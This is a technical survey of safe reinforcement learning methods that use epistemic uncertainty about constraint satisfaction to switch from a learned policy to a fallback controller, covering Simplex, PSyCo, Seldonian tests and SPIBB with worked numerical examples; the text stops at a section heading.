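# Using epistemic uncertainty about constraint satisfaction to trigger fallback behaviour in safety-critical reinforcement learning

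## What the learner is unsure of, and what it can do about it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent, or learner) learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Reward alone is not enough for robots, vehicles, power grids and insulin pumps. A robot arm that inserts plugs quickly but sometimes crushes the socket may collect plenty of reward, so engineers add constraints, which are conditions the agent must meet whatever the reward, usually with at least a stated probability. The agent has only limited data from which to estimate whether it meets them, so one family of methods measures how uncertain that estimate is. Where the uncertainty is too high, these methods switch from the learned policy to a conservative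 fallback policy, such as a braking manoeuvre or a controller that engineers verified beforehand.

### The constrained decision process

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. The agent does not know $P$ in advance. Its policy $\pi$ gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, $V_r^\pi$, in which later rewards usually count for a little less than earlier ones.

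A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit that the policy has to respect. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing it. One of the most popular gives each step a cost $c(s,a)$ and caps the expected total cost $V_c^\pi$:

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \xi .$$

Another, the joint chance constraint, caps the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any step $h$ of an episode of length $H$:

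$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } h \le H\big) \le \xi .$$

Two policies can have the same expected cost but very different probabilities of a violation. Suppose every step in a forbidden zone has a cost of 1, with no discounting. One policy enters the zone in one episode out of a hundred and gets stuck there for 100 steps. Another enters the zone for a single step in every episode. Both have an expected cost of 1 per episode, but the probability of a violation in an episode is 1% for the first policy and 100% for the second.

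Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of a violation never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping that number also caps the probability. This cap is conservative, because limiting the expected number to 0.01 would rule out the policy that gets stuck, even though its violation probability is exactly 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a cost constraint can imply the probabilistic one if the cost is chosen suitably, but that the two are not equivalent.

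Fallback methods often start from a yes-or-no signal of whether a constraint has been violated. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), which trains a robot arm directly on physical hardware, sets this signal to 1 at a violation and 0 otherwise. On the real robot, the signal comes from force thresholds, keep-out regions or human annotations of failure. The learner then estimates the chance that a violation will occur at some point after a given action, with later violations counting for less.

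### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a robot has two ways of lifting a glass, by the side and by the rim. It has tried the side grip 50 times and broken one glass. It has tried the rim grip 50,000 times and broken 1,000. Both grips have an estimated violation risk of 2%, but the estimates deserve very different amounts of trust. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate, $n$ for the number of trials and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for rates near zero, is

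$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

| Grip | Trials | Broken glasses | Estimated risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| Rim | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.88% to 2.13% |

Suppose the constraint allows breakages in at most 5% of lifts. The whole interval for the rim grip lies below this limit, so the robot can use that grip. The interval for the side grip extends to twice the limit. If the robot treated all breakage rates as equally likely before the trials, it should now assign a probability of about 27% to the side grip breaking more than 5% of glasses, which leaves 73% confidence that the grip satisfies the constraint. The robot therefore needs to be cautious only with the side grip. If the limit were 1%, it would have to give up the rim grip as well, but because the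 trials show that it breaks too many glasses, not because its breakage rate is too uncertain.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world and remains however much data the learner gathers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. The remaining uncertainty about the rim grip is almost all aleatoric, because about one glass in fifty will break and the robot cannot predict which. The side grip also involves chance, but there the robot has epistemic uncertainty about the breakage rate as well.

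"Aleatoric" means "relating to chance" and "epistemic" means "relating to knowledge", but researchers use the words in different ways, as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out. One of the differences that matter for a fallback mechanism is that the split depends on the model. A coin toss looks like pure chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model of analysis. If the robot had a camera that could see hairline cracks, part of its 2% would become something it could learn.

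Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict over what counts as very uncertain. Suppose the robot has narrowed the breakage rate of a third grip to either 0% or 8%, with even odds. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, shows that this belief scores high if epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, and low if it means the number of models not yet ruled out. The disagreement definition seems better for safety decisions, because the average rate of 4% satisfies the 5% limit even though there is an even chance that the true rate exceeds it.

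*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the common definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data would remove, fails unless one specifies which data. In the paper's construction, all training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, while the labels in another region all equal a hidden bit. A single example from the other region reveals the bit, but no number of examples from the training region does. A robot in this position could lift dry glasses for a year and learn nothing about wet ones. A fallback mechanism can itself create this problem by keeping the learner out of the states where it would collect the missing data.

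### The gate

The gate is the rule that chooses between the task policy, which pursues the reward, and the fallback policy. Write $\hat q(s,a)$ for the estimated probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a violation, and $u(s,a)$ for the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate. The fallback policy acts if

$$\hat q(s,a) \ge \tau_{\text{risk}} \quad \text{or} \quad u(s,a) \ge \tau_{\text{epi}} ,$$

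and otherwise the task policy's action goes ahead. The rule of Shithil and Liu has exactly this form. In the glass example, both grips pass a risk test set at 5%. If $u$ is half the width of the interval and its threshold is one percentage point, the rim grip passes the uncertainty test too, at 0.12 points, and the side grip fails it at 5.1.

The uncertainty test is necessary because a neural network returns a risk estimate for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the estimate alone doesn't show whether it is based on thousands of similar cases or on extrapolation. Data on violations are also scarce, because collecting them can damage robots, and a model trained on few violations can easily be too optimistic in unfamiliar situations. The risk test is still necessary because a danger the learner has met many times has high risk but low epistemic uncertainty,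 so a gate based only on uncertainty would let it through.

Shithil and Liu compared the variants on pulling the middle block out of a stack and carrying a nut to a peg, both in simulation, and on plugging in a USB connector with a real robot arm. Summed over the tasks, the combined gate had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than a gate on risk alone and 31.1% fewer than a gate on uncertainty alone, which did worst. Adding the uncertainty test to the risk test cut unsafe events by 53.1% on the USB task (from an average of 32 to 15 per three-hour training session), 34.2% on the block task and 13.9% on the nut task. The USB figures come from only three sessions per method, so the size of that reduction is imprecise, but its direction matches the other two tasks. Success rates also rose, by 17 percentage points on the USB task and 4 on the block task.

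A softer approach weighs the same two numbers against progress towards the goal. In a collision-avoidance simulation in *Fully Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp, 2019), the controller scores each of 11 headings by adding 200 times the variance of the collision prediction, 25 times the predicted collision probability and 3 times the distance to the goal, then chooses the heading with the lowest total. A large enough reduction in distance to the goal can therefore outweigh the uncertainty, whereas an action rejected by a gate stays rejected however large its reward.

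### Uncertainty about something else

The $u$ in the gate should be uncertainty about the constraint. Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp measure uncertainty in the collision prediction itself, and Shithil and Liu measure it in the predicted risk of a violation. Many systems instead use a proxy that is easier to measure.

The commonest stand-in is uncertainty about reward. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, trains a controller for a local electricity grid. Its reward $R$ is the negative of the operating cost, and a separate constraint cost $C$ adds up voltage violations, overloaded lines and failures of the power-flow calculation. Training folds them into a single number, $R - \lambda C$, where the weight $\lambda$ rises while the constraint cost exceeds its tolerance and falls while it stays below. When the epistemic uncertainty about the long-run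 total of this number is too high, a conservative optimisation program takes over the grid. If $\hat R$ and $\hat C$ are the estimated long-run totals, the variance of the combined total across plausible models is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R) + \lambda^2 \operatorname{Var}(\hat C) - 2\lambda \operatorname{Cov}(\hat R, \hat C).$$

Zhang uses a distance between distributions instead of the variance in this formula, but the mixing is the same. An unusual electricity price could trip the gate while every voltage is safe. A policy that stayed well within its limit throughout training may end with $\lambda$ close to zero, which almost removes the constraint from the measure.

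Uncertainty about the best action is another stand-in. One trains several agents separately on the same problem, as an ensemble, and calls the backup policy when they disagree about what to do. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* points out that agents may disagree because several actions are equally good. If half would pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, they disagree completely although nothing is wrong. Eilers, Burton and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the disagreement in the most similar familiar situation, so that only the excess counts. This removes some false alarms, but it doesn't help when all the agents agree on an action that none of them has reason to think safe.

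Last, there is uncertainty about the dynamics, meaning which state comes next. A model of a laundry robot may be very uncertain about how a towel will fold even when every possible fold is harmless. It may also predict the arm's path to the millimetre but contain no information about how hard the arm can press before something cracks. These other uncertainties can stand in for uncertainty about the constraint when something unfamiliar raises them all together, as a storm or a broken sensor might, but not when the data lack information only about the constraint.

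### From Simplex to learned controllers

Engineers used trusted controllers to supervise untrusted ones well before anyone did so in reinforcement learning. Factories were keeping outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could stop production, and Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described the Simplex architecture as a remedy. Under Simplex, the new software runs live, and a trusted safety unit can take over from it. The designers divide the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (those with damage or injury) and hazardous states in between, and write safety specifications that exclude the mishap states. In a demonstration, audience members inserted arbitrary bugs into the software that kept an inverted pendulum upright, and they could improve the control but not degrade it.

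Sha later summarised the switching rule in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*: the system always rejects a command that might lead to instability, and gives any other command the benefit of the doubt. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose new and complex main flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler secondary controller could still stabilise. The secondary controller is based on the long-proven control laws of the 747.

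The same arrangement appeared in reinforcement learning in 2008, when *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, combined a safety function with a backup policy. The safety function predicts the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took an action and then left control to the backup policy. A reward below a set threshold counts as damage. When the agent reaches an unknown state, where it has no grounds to call any action safe, the backup policy takes over and leads it back to known states. In a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, which can damage itself by "humming" at high power, the agent explored large parts of the state space without a damaging step and collected enough data to learn the optimal policy. In practice, a safety function has to be learned from limited data, so it has errors. Hans and colleagues left several questions open,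 including how to estimate these errors, which is the problem of epistemic uncertainty about the constraint.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps the engineers' model of the plant. It starts from the recoverable region, the set of states from which a verified baseline controller can still guarantee safety. For a rover whose baseline controller brakes, the stopping distance from speed $v$ is $v^2/(2a_{\max})$, which is 0.2 metres at the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second and maximum braking of 1.6 metres per second squared. The paper adds a safety distance of 0.2 metres, plus 0.01 metres for obstacles that protrude between the sensors. At top speed, the baseline controller therefore takes over if a one-step simulation of the neural network's next action brings the nearest sensor reading below 0.41 metres.

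In the original Simplex, the baseline controller stayed in charge after a switch. The neural version returns control to the network once the rover is far enough from danger, and retrains the network in the meantime. During retraining, the network keeps proposing actions that are not executed, and each proposal that would have triggered the switch receives a penalty of 20,000. After about 71,000 such updates, the network, running alone, triggered the switch in 8 of 1,000 test runs, down from 100, and reached its target in 970, up from 865. A separate experiment with an inverted pendulum showed that the penalty was essential. Controllers trained only on the baseline's replacement actions ended all 1,000 test runs with an unrecoverable action, while none of the runs ended that way for controllers trained on their own penalised mistakes.

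Neither version of Simplex measures epistemic uncertainty, and neither needs to as long as the engineers can compute from a trustworthy model whether the next state is recoverable. No such model exists for a robot that works from camera images among objects it has never handled, so the switching condition has to rely on an estimate from data.

The learner can estimate whether it will satisfy a constraint at three levels. At the policy level, it uses past episodes to estimate the probability that a whole policy stays within its limit, and the gate that triggers the fallback chooses between policies before the next episode starts. At the action level, a safety critic (a learned function that estimates the probability of a future violation after an action) scores each proposed action, and the gate can intervene during an episode. At the world-model level, the learner predicts what would follow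 from an action and checks the predicted futures for violations, so uncertainty in the prediction carries over to the safety estimate. Policies are the easiest of the three to assess by counting, because one can run a policy many times and record how often it breaks the constraint. This rarely works for a single action, because a robot with cameras almost never sees the same image twice and so has few repeated trials to count.

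## Confidence that a whole policy meets its constraint

Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, measure confidence in a whole policy by counting the episodes that respect the constraint. Their method, PSyCo (Policy Synthesis under probabilistic Constraints), starts from a requirement with two parts. The satisfaction probability $p_{\text{req}}$ is the share of episodes that must respect the constraint, which limits how often chance may lead to a violation (aleatoric uncertainty). The confidence $c_{\text{req}}$ is how sure the learner must be that the policy reaches this share, which addresses epistemic uncertainty about the policy's true satisfaction rate.

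### Counting episodes

To check a policy, PSyCo keeps it fixed and runs it repeatedly. Episodes have a maximum length, so every run ends with an answer: a satisfaction or a violation. Let $s$ and $v$ be the two counts. Before the first episode, the method treats every satisfaction probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior distribution $\text{Beta}(s+1, v+1)$, whose density at $p$ is proportional to $p^s(1-p)^v$. The confidence in constraint satisfaction is the part of this distribution that lies above the required probability:

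$$c_{\text{sat}} = \int_{p_{\text{req}}}^{1} \text{Beta}(p;\, s+1,\, v+1)\, dp .$$

The 73% confidence in the side grip for lifting glasses is the value of this integral for 49 unbroken glasses, one broken glass and a required probability of 95%.

If there are no violations, the integral simplifies to $1 - p_{\text{req}}^{\,s+1}$. The number of clean episodes that a policy needs is therefore the smallest whole number $s$ with

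$$s \ge \frac{\ln(1-c_{\text{req}})}{\ln p_{\text{req}}} - 1 .$$

For $p_{\text{req}} = 0.85$ and $c_{\text{req}} = 0.98$, the right-hand side is 23.07, so 24 episodes are enough if none violates the constraint. If one episode violates it, 35 satisfying episodes are needed.

| Required probability | Clean episodes for 98% confidence | Satisfying episodes needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 24 | 35 |
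| 90% | 37 | 54 |
| 99% | 389 | 579 |
| 99.9% | 3,910 | 5,830 |

For strict requirements, the first count is close to $3.9/(1-p_{\text{req}})$, so reducing the allowed violation rate to a tenth requires about ten times as many episodes. At ten minutes per episode, a physical robot would need 27 days to run 3,910 episodes.

Belzner and Wirsing's Bayesian verification recalculates $c_{\text{sat}}$ after every episode. The policy passes once $c_{\text{sat}}$ reaches $c_{\text{req}}$ and fails once $1 - c_{\text{sat}}$ does. They describe $c_{\text{req}}$ as limiting the rate of wrong verdicts, but the limit holds only on average, over policies whose true satisfaction probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, a policy that satisfies the constraint in 84% of episodes, when 85% is required, has a 1.5% chance of passing on its first 24 episodes and a further 0.9% chance of passing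 with 35 satisfactions and one violation. Together these already exceed the 2% limit, and the policy can still pass later. An engineer who expects many candidates to be close to the required satisfaction probability should therefore ask for more confidence than the formula suggests.

### Confidence as a learning signal

Verification judges a finished policy. To produce policies that are likely to pass, Belzner and Wirsing also use the confidence during training, in an algorithm called Safe Neural Evolutionary Strategies (SNES). In each round SNES makes $N$ copies of the policy network, adds a different random perturbation $\epsilon_j$ to the weights of each copy, and runs an episode with it. It then shifts the weights $\theta$ towards the perturbations that did well:

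$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{\sigma N} \sum_j \big[\lambda R_j - (1-\lambda) C_j\big]\, \epsilon_j , \qquad \lambda = \frac{\max(0,\; c_{\text{sat}} - c_{\text{req}})}{1 - c_{\text{req}}} .$$

Here $R_j$ and $C_j$ are the normalised reward and cost of episode $j$, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the size of the perturbations. When confidence is 98% or lower, $\lambda$ is zero, so the learner ignores reward and only reduces cost. At 99% confidence, reward and cost have equal weight. In the 85% example, $\lambda$ is 0.14 after 24 clean episodes and 0.94 after 40.

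When confidence is too low, SNES falls back to a conservative learning objective, but no other policy takes over. The policy in training keeps acting and can keep violating the constraint. SNES is therefore suited only to simulators or settings where violations during training do no harm.

The paper's pseudocode leaves the counting unclear. It updates the violations with $v \leftarrow v + N - s$, which is right only if $s$ is the number of satisfying episodes in the current round. If $s$ were a running total, two rounds of 20 satisfying episodes would make $v$ equal to $-20$. The confidence can't be based on a single round either, because with a required probability of 90%, even 20 satisfying episodes out of 20 give a confidence of only 89%, so the reward would never count. The consistent reading is that each round adds its satisfactions to one running total and its violations to another.

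### Particle Dance and Obstacle Run

Belzner and Wirsing tested SNES in two small simulations, with 20 perturbed copies per round, a required confidence of 98% and five repetitions. In Particle Dance, the agent follows a randomly moving particle across a plane and earns more reward the closer it stays. Coming within 0.1 units counts as a collision, so staying close raises both the reward and the risk of a collision. The constraint allows at most one collision per 50-step episode in one version and at most four in the other. The agent learned to follow the particle, and the share of episodes that met the constraint settled just above the required level. It earned less reward under the stricter constraint.

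Every 1,000 episodes, Belzner and Wirsing froze the policy and tested it with Bayesian verification for at most 1,000 further episodes. The confidence from these separate tests rose over the 60,000 episodes of training, but they note that SNES may still produce a policy that breaks the requirement. This is unsurprising because SNES tends to settle just above the limit, where a small change in the weights can push the policy below it.

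In Obstacle Run, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid to a corner while an obstacle moves at random. The agent loses one point per step, and at least 90% of episodes must stay within the permitted number of collisions. A faster route scores higher and leaves less time for a collision, so the agent easily passed the 90% mark. However, the early policies were likely to violate the constraint, and the confidence SNES computed during training lagged behind the confidence from separate tests of the frozen policies.

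Belzner and Wirsing also compared SNES with a simpler weighting, which replaces the confidence by the observed share of satisfying episodes $\hat p$:

$$\lambda = \frac{\max(0,\; \hat p - p_{\text{req}})}{1 - p_{\text{req}}} .$$

Over 12 repetitions of Particle Dance with at most one collision allowed, this maximum-likelihood version satisfied the constraint more often than required and earned less reward than SNES. The formulas suggest that this is because the maximum-likelihood rule can keep $\lambda$ low even when data are plentiful. If the requirement is 85% and 900 of 1,000 episodes have satisfied it, SNES's confidence that the requirement holds is almost 100%, so its $\lambda$ is close to 1. The maximum-likelihood rule sets $\lambda$ to one third, and more data at the same rate would not change that. With little data, the maximum-likelihood rule can give the higher $\lambda$. After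 three episodes that all satisfy the constraint, it sets $\lambda$ to 1, while SNES, at 48% confidence, sets it to 0. The result therefore shows that SNES uses its safety margin more efficiently once data are plentiful. It is weaker evidence that caution about scarce data helped, because the two rules also aim at different margins.

The main weakness, which Belzner and Wirsing acknowledge, is that the policy changes while episodes are being counted. The Beta formula assumes that all episodes come from one policy with one satisfaction probability, but the running totals mix episodes from thousands of different policies. Suppose 27,000 of the first 30,000 episodes satisfied an 85% requirement and the policy then began to violate the constraint every time. The computed confidence would stay above 98% for about another 1,600 episodes. The estimate also changes the policy it is meant to assess,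 because a high value shifts the weight to reward during learning. Belzner and Wirsing have no proof that the process converges. These problems don't arise when testing a frozen policy.

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) separates training from testing. Its algorithm also trains by evolution, on a limited set of scenarios, each of which fixes the starting state and the disturbances. It then freezes the policy and tests it on new, randomly drawn scenarios. Any scenario in which the policy breaks the constraint or earns less than a declared minimum joins the training set, and the cycle repeats until a policy passes or the computing budget runs out. A policy that passes is certified, with 99% confidence, to violate the requirement in at most 1% of scenarios.

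Repeated testing gives a bad policy several chances to pass by luck, but the test here is strict enough to keep that risk small. A policy had to complete well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios without a failure. One that fails in more than 1% of scenarios has less than a 0.005% chance of passing 1,000 in a row, so even with a hundred attempts, the total chance of accepting a bad policy would stay below 0.5%. Because a single failure is enough for rejection, the test also rejects some policies that meet the 1% limit. For example, a policy that fails in one scenario out of 500 is well within the limit, but has an 86% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 scenarios.

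Curcio and colleagues applied the safety part of this test to 25 ready-made policies for simulated walking robots from a public library, and 19 failed. Their own policy for the hardest robot, a humanoid, passed with a guaranteed minimum reward of 12,240, above the average rewards reported for the other methods they compared it with. Training took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or roughly 10,900 processor-hours. The standard methods took 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card.

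### Testing a new policy on old data

A hospital can't try a new dosing policy on thousands of patients to find out whether it is safe, but it has records of patients treated under the existing policy. One family of methods tests the new policy on these records and keeps the existing policy as the fallback unless the data support a change.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, reweight the records by importance sampling. Let $\pi_b$ be the policy that produced the data and $\pi_e$ the one under evaluation. The method multiplies the total reward $G_i$ of recorded episode $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by how much more likely the new policy was to choose the same actions:

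$$X_i = G_i \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

If the old policy gives some probability to every action the new one might take, the average of the $X_i$ is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance. But the product can become enormous. If the new policy chooses the recorded action with probability 0.9 at every step and the old one with probability 0.6, the product after 50 steps is about 640 million, and a few episodes dominate the average.

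The test therefore uses a lower confidence bound instead of the average. Thomas and his co-authors offer three. The most careful cuts off large values at a level $b$, so that $Y_i = \min(X_i, b)$, and subtracts two penalties from their mean:

$$\bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_Y^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes, $\hat\sigma_Y^2$ their sample variance and $\delta$ the permitted chance of error. This bound needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it is expensive. With 1,000 episodes, a cut-off of 10 and $\delta = 5\%$, the last term alone takes off 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1.

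The second bound comes from Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed. The third, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies. In a simulation with heavy-tailed data and a permitted error of 5%, the first bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials at any sample size. The t-test was too cautious at first, with an error rate below 5% that approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout. For a safety decision, the first bound provides a guarantee but may reject good policies for a long time, while the other two are approximations that are usually accurate but can exceed their stated error.

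Choosing and testing the candidate on the same data would invalidate any of these bounds. If a program tests two policies and returns one that passes, its chance of wrongly approving a policy can be twice $\delta$. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the data to select one candidate and reserve the rest for a single test. If the candidate's lower bound is below the required performance, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

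Performance here means reward, but the same calculation can test a constraint. Give each satisfying episode a total of 1 and each violating episode 0, and the expected total becomes the satisfaction probability, which the lower bound must then bring above $p_{\text{req}}$. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) generalises the test to Seldonian algorithms, which work with any measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour for which the user can compute a confidence bound. An algorithm that turns data $D$ into a solution $\text{alg}(D)$ is Seldonian if

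$$\Pr\big(g(\text{alg}(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The constraint takes this form if $g$ is the violation rate minus its limit. The algorithm may return "No Solution Found", in which case the user keeps the existing solution. An algorithm that always returns this answer is also Seldonian, so the guarantee is useful only when combined with an objective that penalizes refusal.

The probability in this formula describes how often the algorithm would return a bad policy if one collected new data many times, and it holds whatever the true violation rates are. PSyCo's confidence, $c_{\text{sat}}$, describes how strongly to believe that one policy meets its constraint after seeing one set of data, and it depends on the starting assumption. The two nearly agree in simple cases. With the 85% requirement and $\delta = 2\%$, a Seldonian test of a fixed policy would require 25 clean episodes,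 while PSyCo requires 24.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the Seldonian procedure to training from human feedback, a common way to shape a chatbot's answers. The method selects a candidate model using one part of the data and computes an upper confidence bound on unsafe behaviour using the other. If the bound is too high, it returns no solution, as the original procedure does.

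Repeating the test as new data arrive weakens the guarantee. The 2015 paper gave an upper bound of $2\delta$ on the chance of approving at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds. Thomas (2017) corrected this to $k\delta$ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At $\delta = 5\%$, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. If the tests were independent, the chance over 20 rounds would be at most 64%, but the rounds share data, and Thomas leaves open whether that lower figure applies.

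The correction matters for systems that update themselves repeatedly. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) describes a driving agent that adopts a candidate policy only if the candidate's bootstrap lower bound exceeds the estimated performance of the current policy. According to the paper, performance should rise with every update. But each update is another chance for error, and the rule compares the candidate's lower bound with a point estimate for the current policy, which may be too low.

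Old records can also mislead because they omit something that influenced the decisions. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded how the patients looked, the drug will seem better than it is. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) addresses this problem by computing the worst-case difference between a new policy and a baseline, such as the standard of care. The new policy replaces the baseline only if that difference still favours the new policy. More records of the same kind would not remove the doubt, which illustrates Young's point that epistemic uncertainty depends on which data one could collect.

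### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

A test that accepts or rejects a whole policy cannot keep only the changes that the data support. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that applies a separate test to each combination of state and action. If a combination occurs fewer than $N_\wedge$ times in the data, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the state's remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

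Suppose the baseline turns left with probability 0.5, drives straight on with 0.3 and turns right with 0.2, and the data contain 200 left turns, 60 cases of driving straight on and 3 right turns. With a threshold of 10 samples, there are too few right turns to change their probability, so the new policy keeps it at 0.2 and puts the other 0.8 on whichever of the other two actions has the higher estimated return. Three right turns that happened to go well therefore can't make the new policy turn right more often. This fallback is built into the new policy before deployment, whereas an action-level gate intervenes while the policy runs.

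The theorem behind SPIBB states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new policy's expected return is at most $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat V^{\text{new}} - \hat V^{\text{base}}\big) .$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $\gamma$ is the discount per step, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the bracket is the improvement that a model built from the data predicts. In the paper's first experiment, a grid with 25 squares and 4 actions, returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.95. With a threshold of 20 and $\delta = 5\%$, the first term is 128, so the theorem allows a loss more than a hundred times the largest possible one. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million. The evidence that SPIBB is safe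 at practical thresholds therefore comes from experiments.

Laroche and his co-authors tested SPIBB on the grid by generating 100,000 data sets, training a policy on each with several methods, and averaging the performance of each method's worst 1% of policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large data sets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice. A relaxed version of SPIBB, which may lower the probability of an action that is rare in the data but never raise it, stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1%, although the theorem doesn't cover this version. One rival method that guards against the worst case learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal.

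How much SPIBB helps depends on the baseline. On randomly generated problems with a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of cases. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning was safe and performed better, while SPIBB was needlessly cautious on small data sets. Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on a simulated helicopter. Its positions and speeds never repeat exactly, so they replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contained. On average, a standard deep-learning method did worse than the baseline and SPIBB did better. With a threshold of at least 8, SPIBB also beat the baseline in the worst tenth of runs.

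SPIBB compares rewards, so it protects a constraint only if violations lower the reward enough. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) combines SPIBB with the Seldonian approach to handle safety constraints separately from the reward.

All these tests rely on deployment resembling the episodes counted. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, warn that a policy may still be unsafe when a formal check against recorded data finds no violation, because the records may lack the critical situations. They therefore search for failures in states that are risky or rare in the data. Even when the sample is representative, its average can hide a danger. A delivery robot that respects its constraint in 99.9% of episodes may fail on every icy ramp if only one episode in a thousand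 includes one. This robot would pass a test of the whole policy that requires 99%, and the test would give no warning as the robot approached the ramp.

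## Uncertainty about the risk of a single action

A gate that stops a delivery robot at an icy ramp needs an estimate of the risk of the robot's next action. This estimate comes from the safety critic, which is usually a neural network trained on the outcomes of similar actions in similar states.

### How a safety critic learns

Let $c$ be the violation signal (1 or 0) for the current state, and let $Q'$ be the critic's estimate for the next state and the next action. Training moves the critic's output for the current state and action towards the target

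$$y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\, Q' .$$

The target $y$ is 1 at a violation, and later steps are ignored. Otherwise, the target is the critic's own estimate at the next step, multiplied by a discount $\gamma$. Estimates of danger therefore spread backwards from a collision, one step at a time. Researchers call $y$ a Bellman target and this kind of learning bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the bootstrap that resamples data.

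With $\gamma = 1$, the output would estimate the probability of a violation at any later time. Most systems use a slightly smaller value, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ a violation that is certain to happen in 50 steps gets a value of only 0.61. The estimate also depends on which policy chooses the later actions. If the fallback policy can take over, a low value may mean that the action is harmless or that the fallback policy would prevent a violation afterwards.

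*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) bases its gate on this estimate alone. If the estimated risk of the task policy's action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained to choose actions with low estimated risk acts instead. The critic and the recovery policy both need examples of violations before the task begins. The researchers produced these deliberately, for instance by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a task that required pulling one block out from among others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, but the method did much worse without pre-training.

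Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by dividing the number of task successes during training by the number of violations. Their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times on a surgical research robot that avoided obstacles using camera images. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred, so the critic had estimated a high risk but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Without an uncertainty test, however, an action with a low risk estimate passes the gate even if little data supports that estimate.

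### Ensembles, dropout and evidential regression

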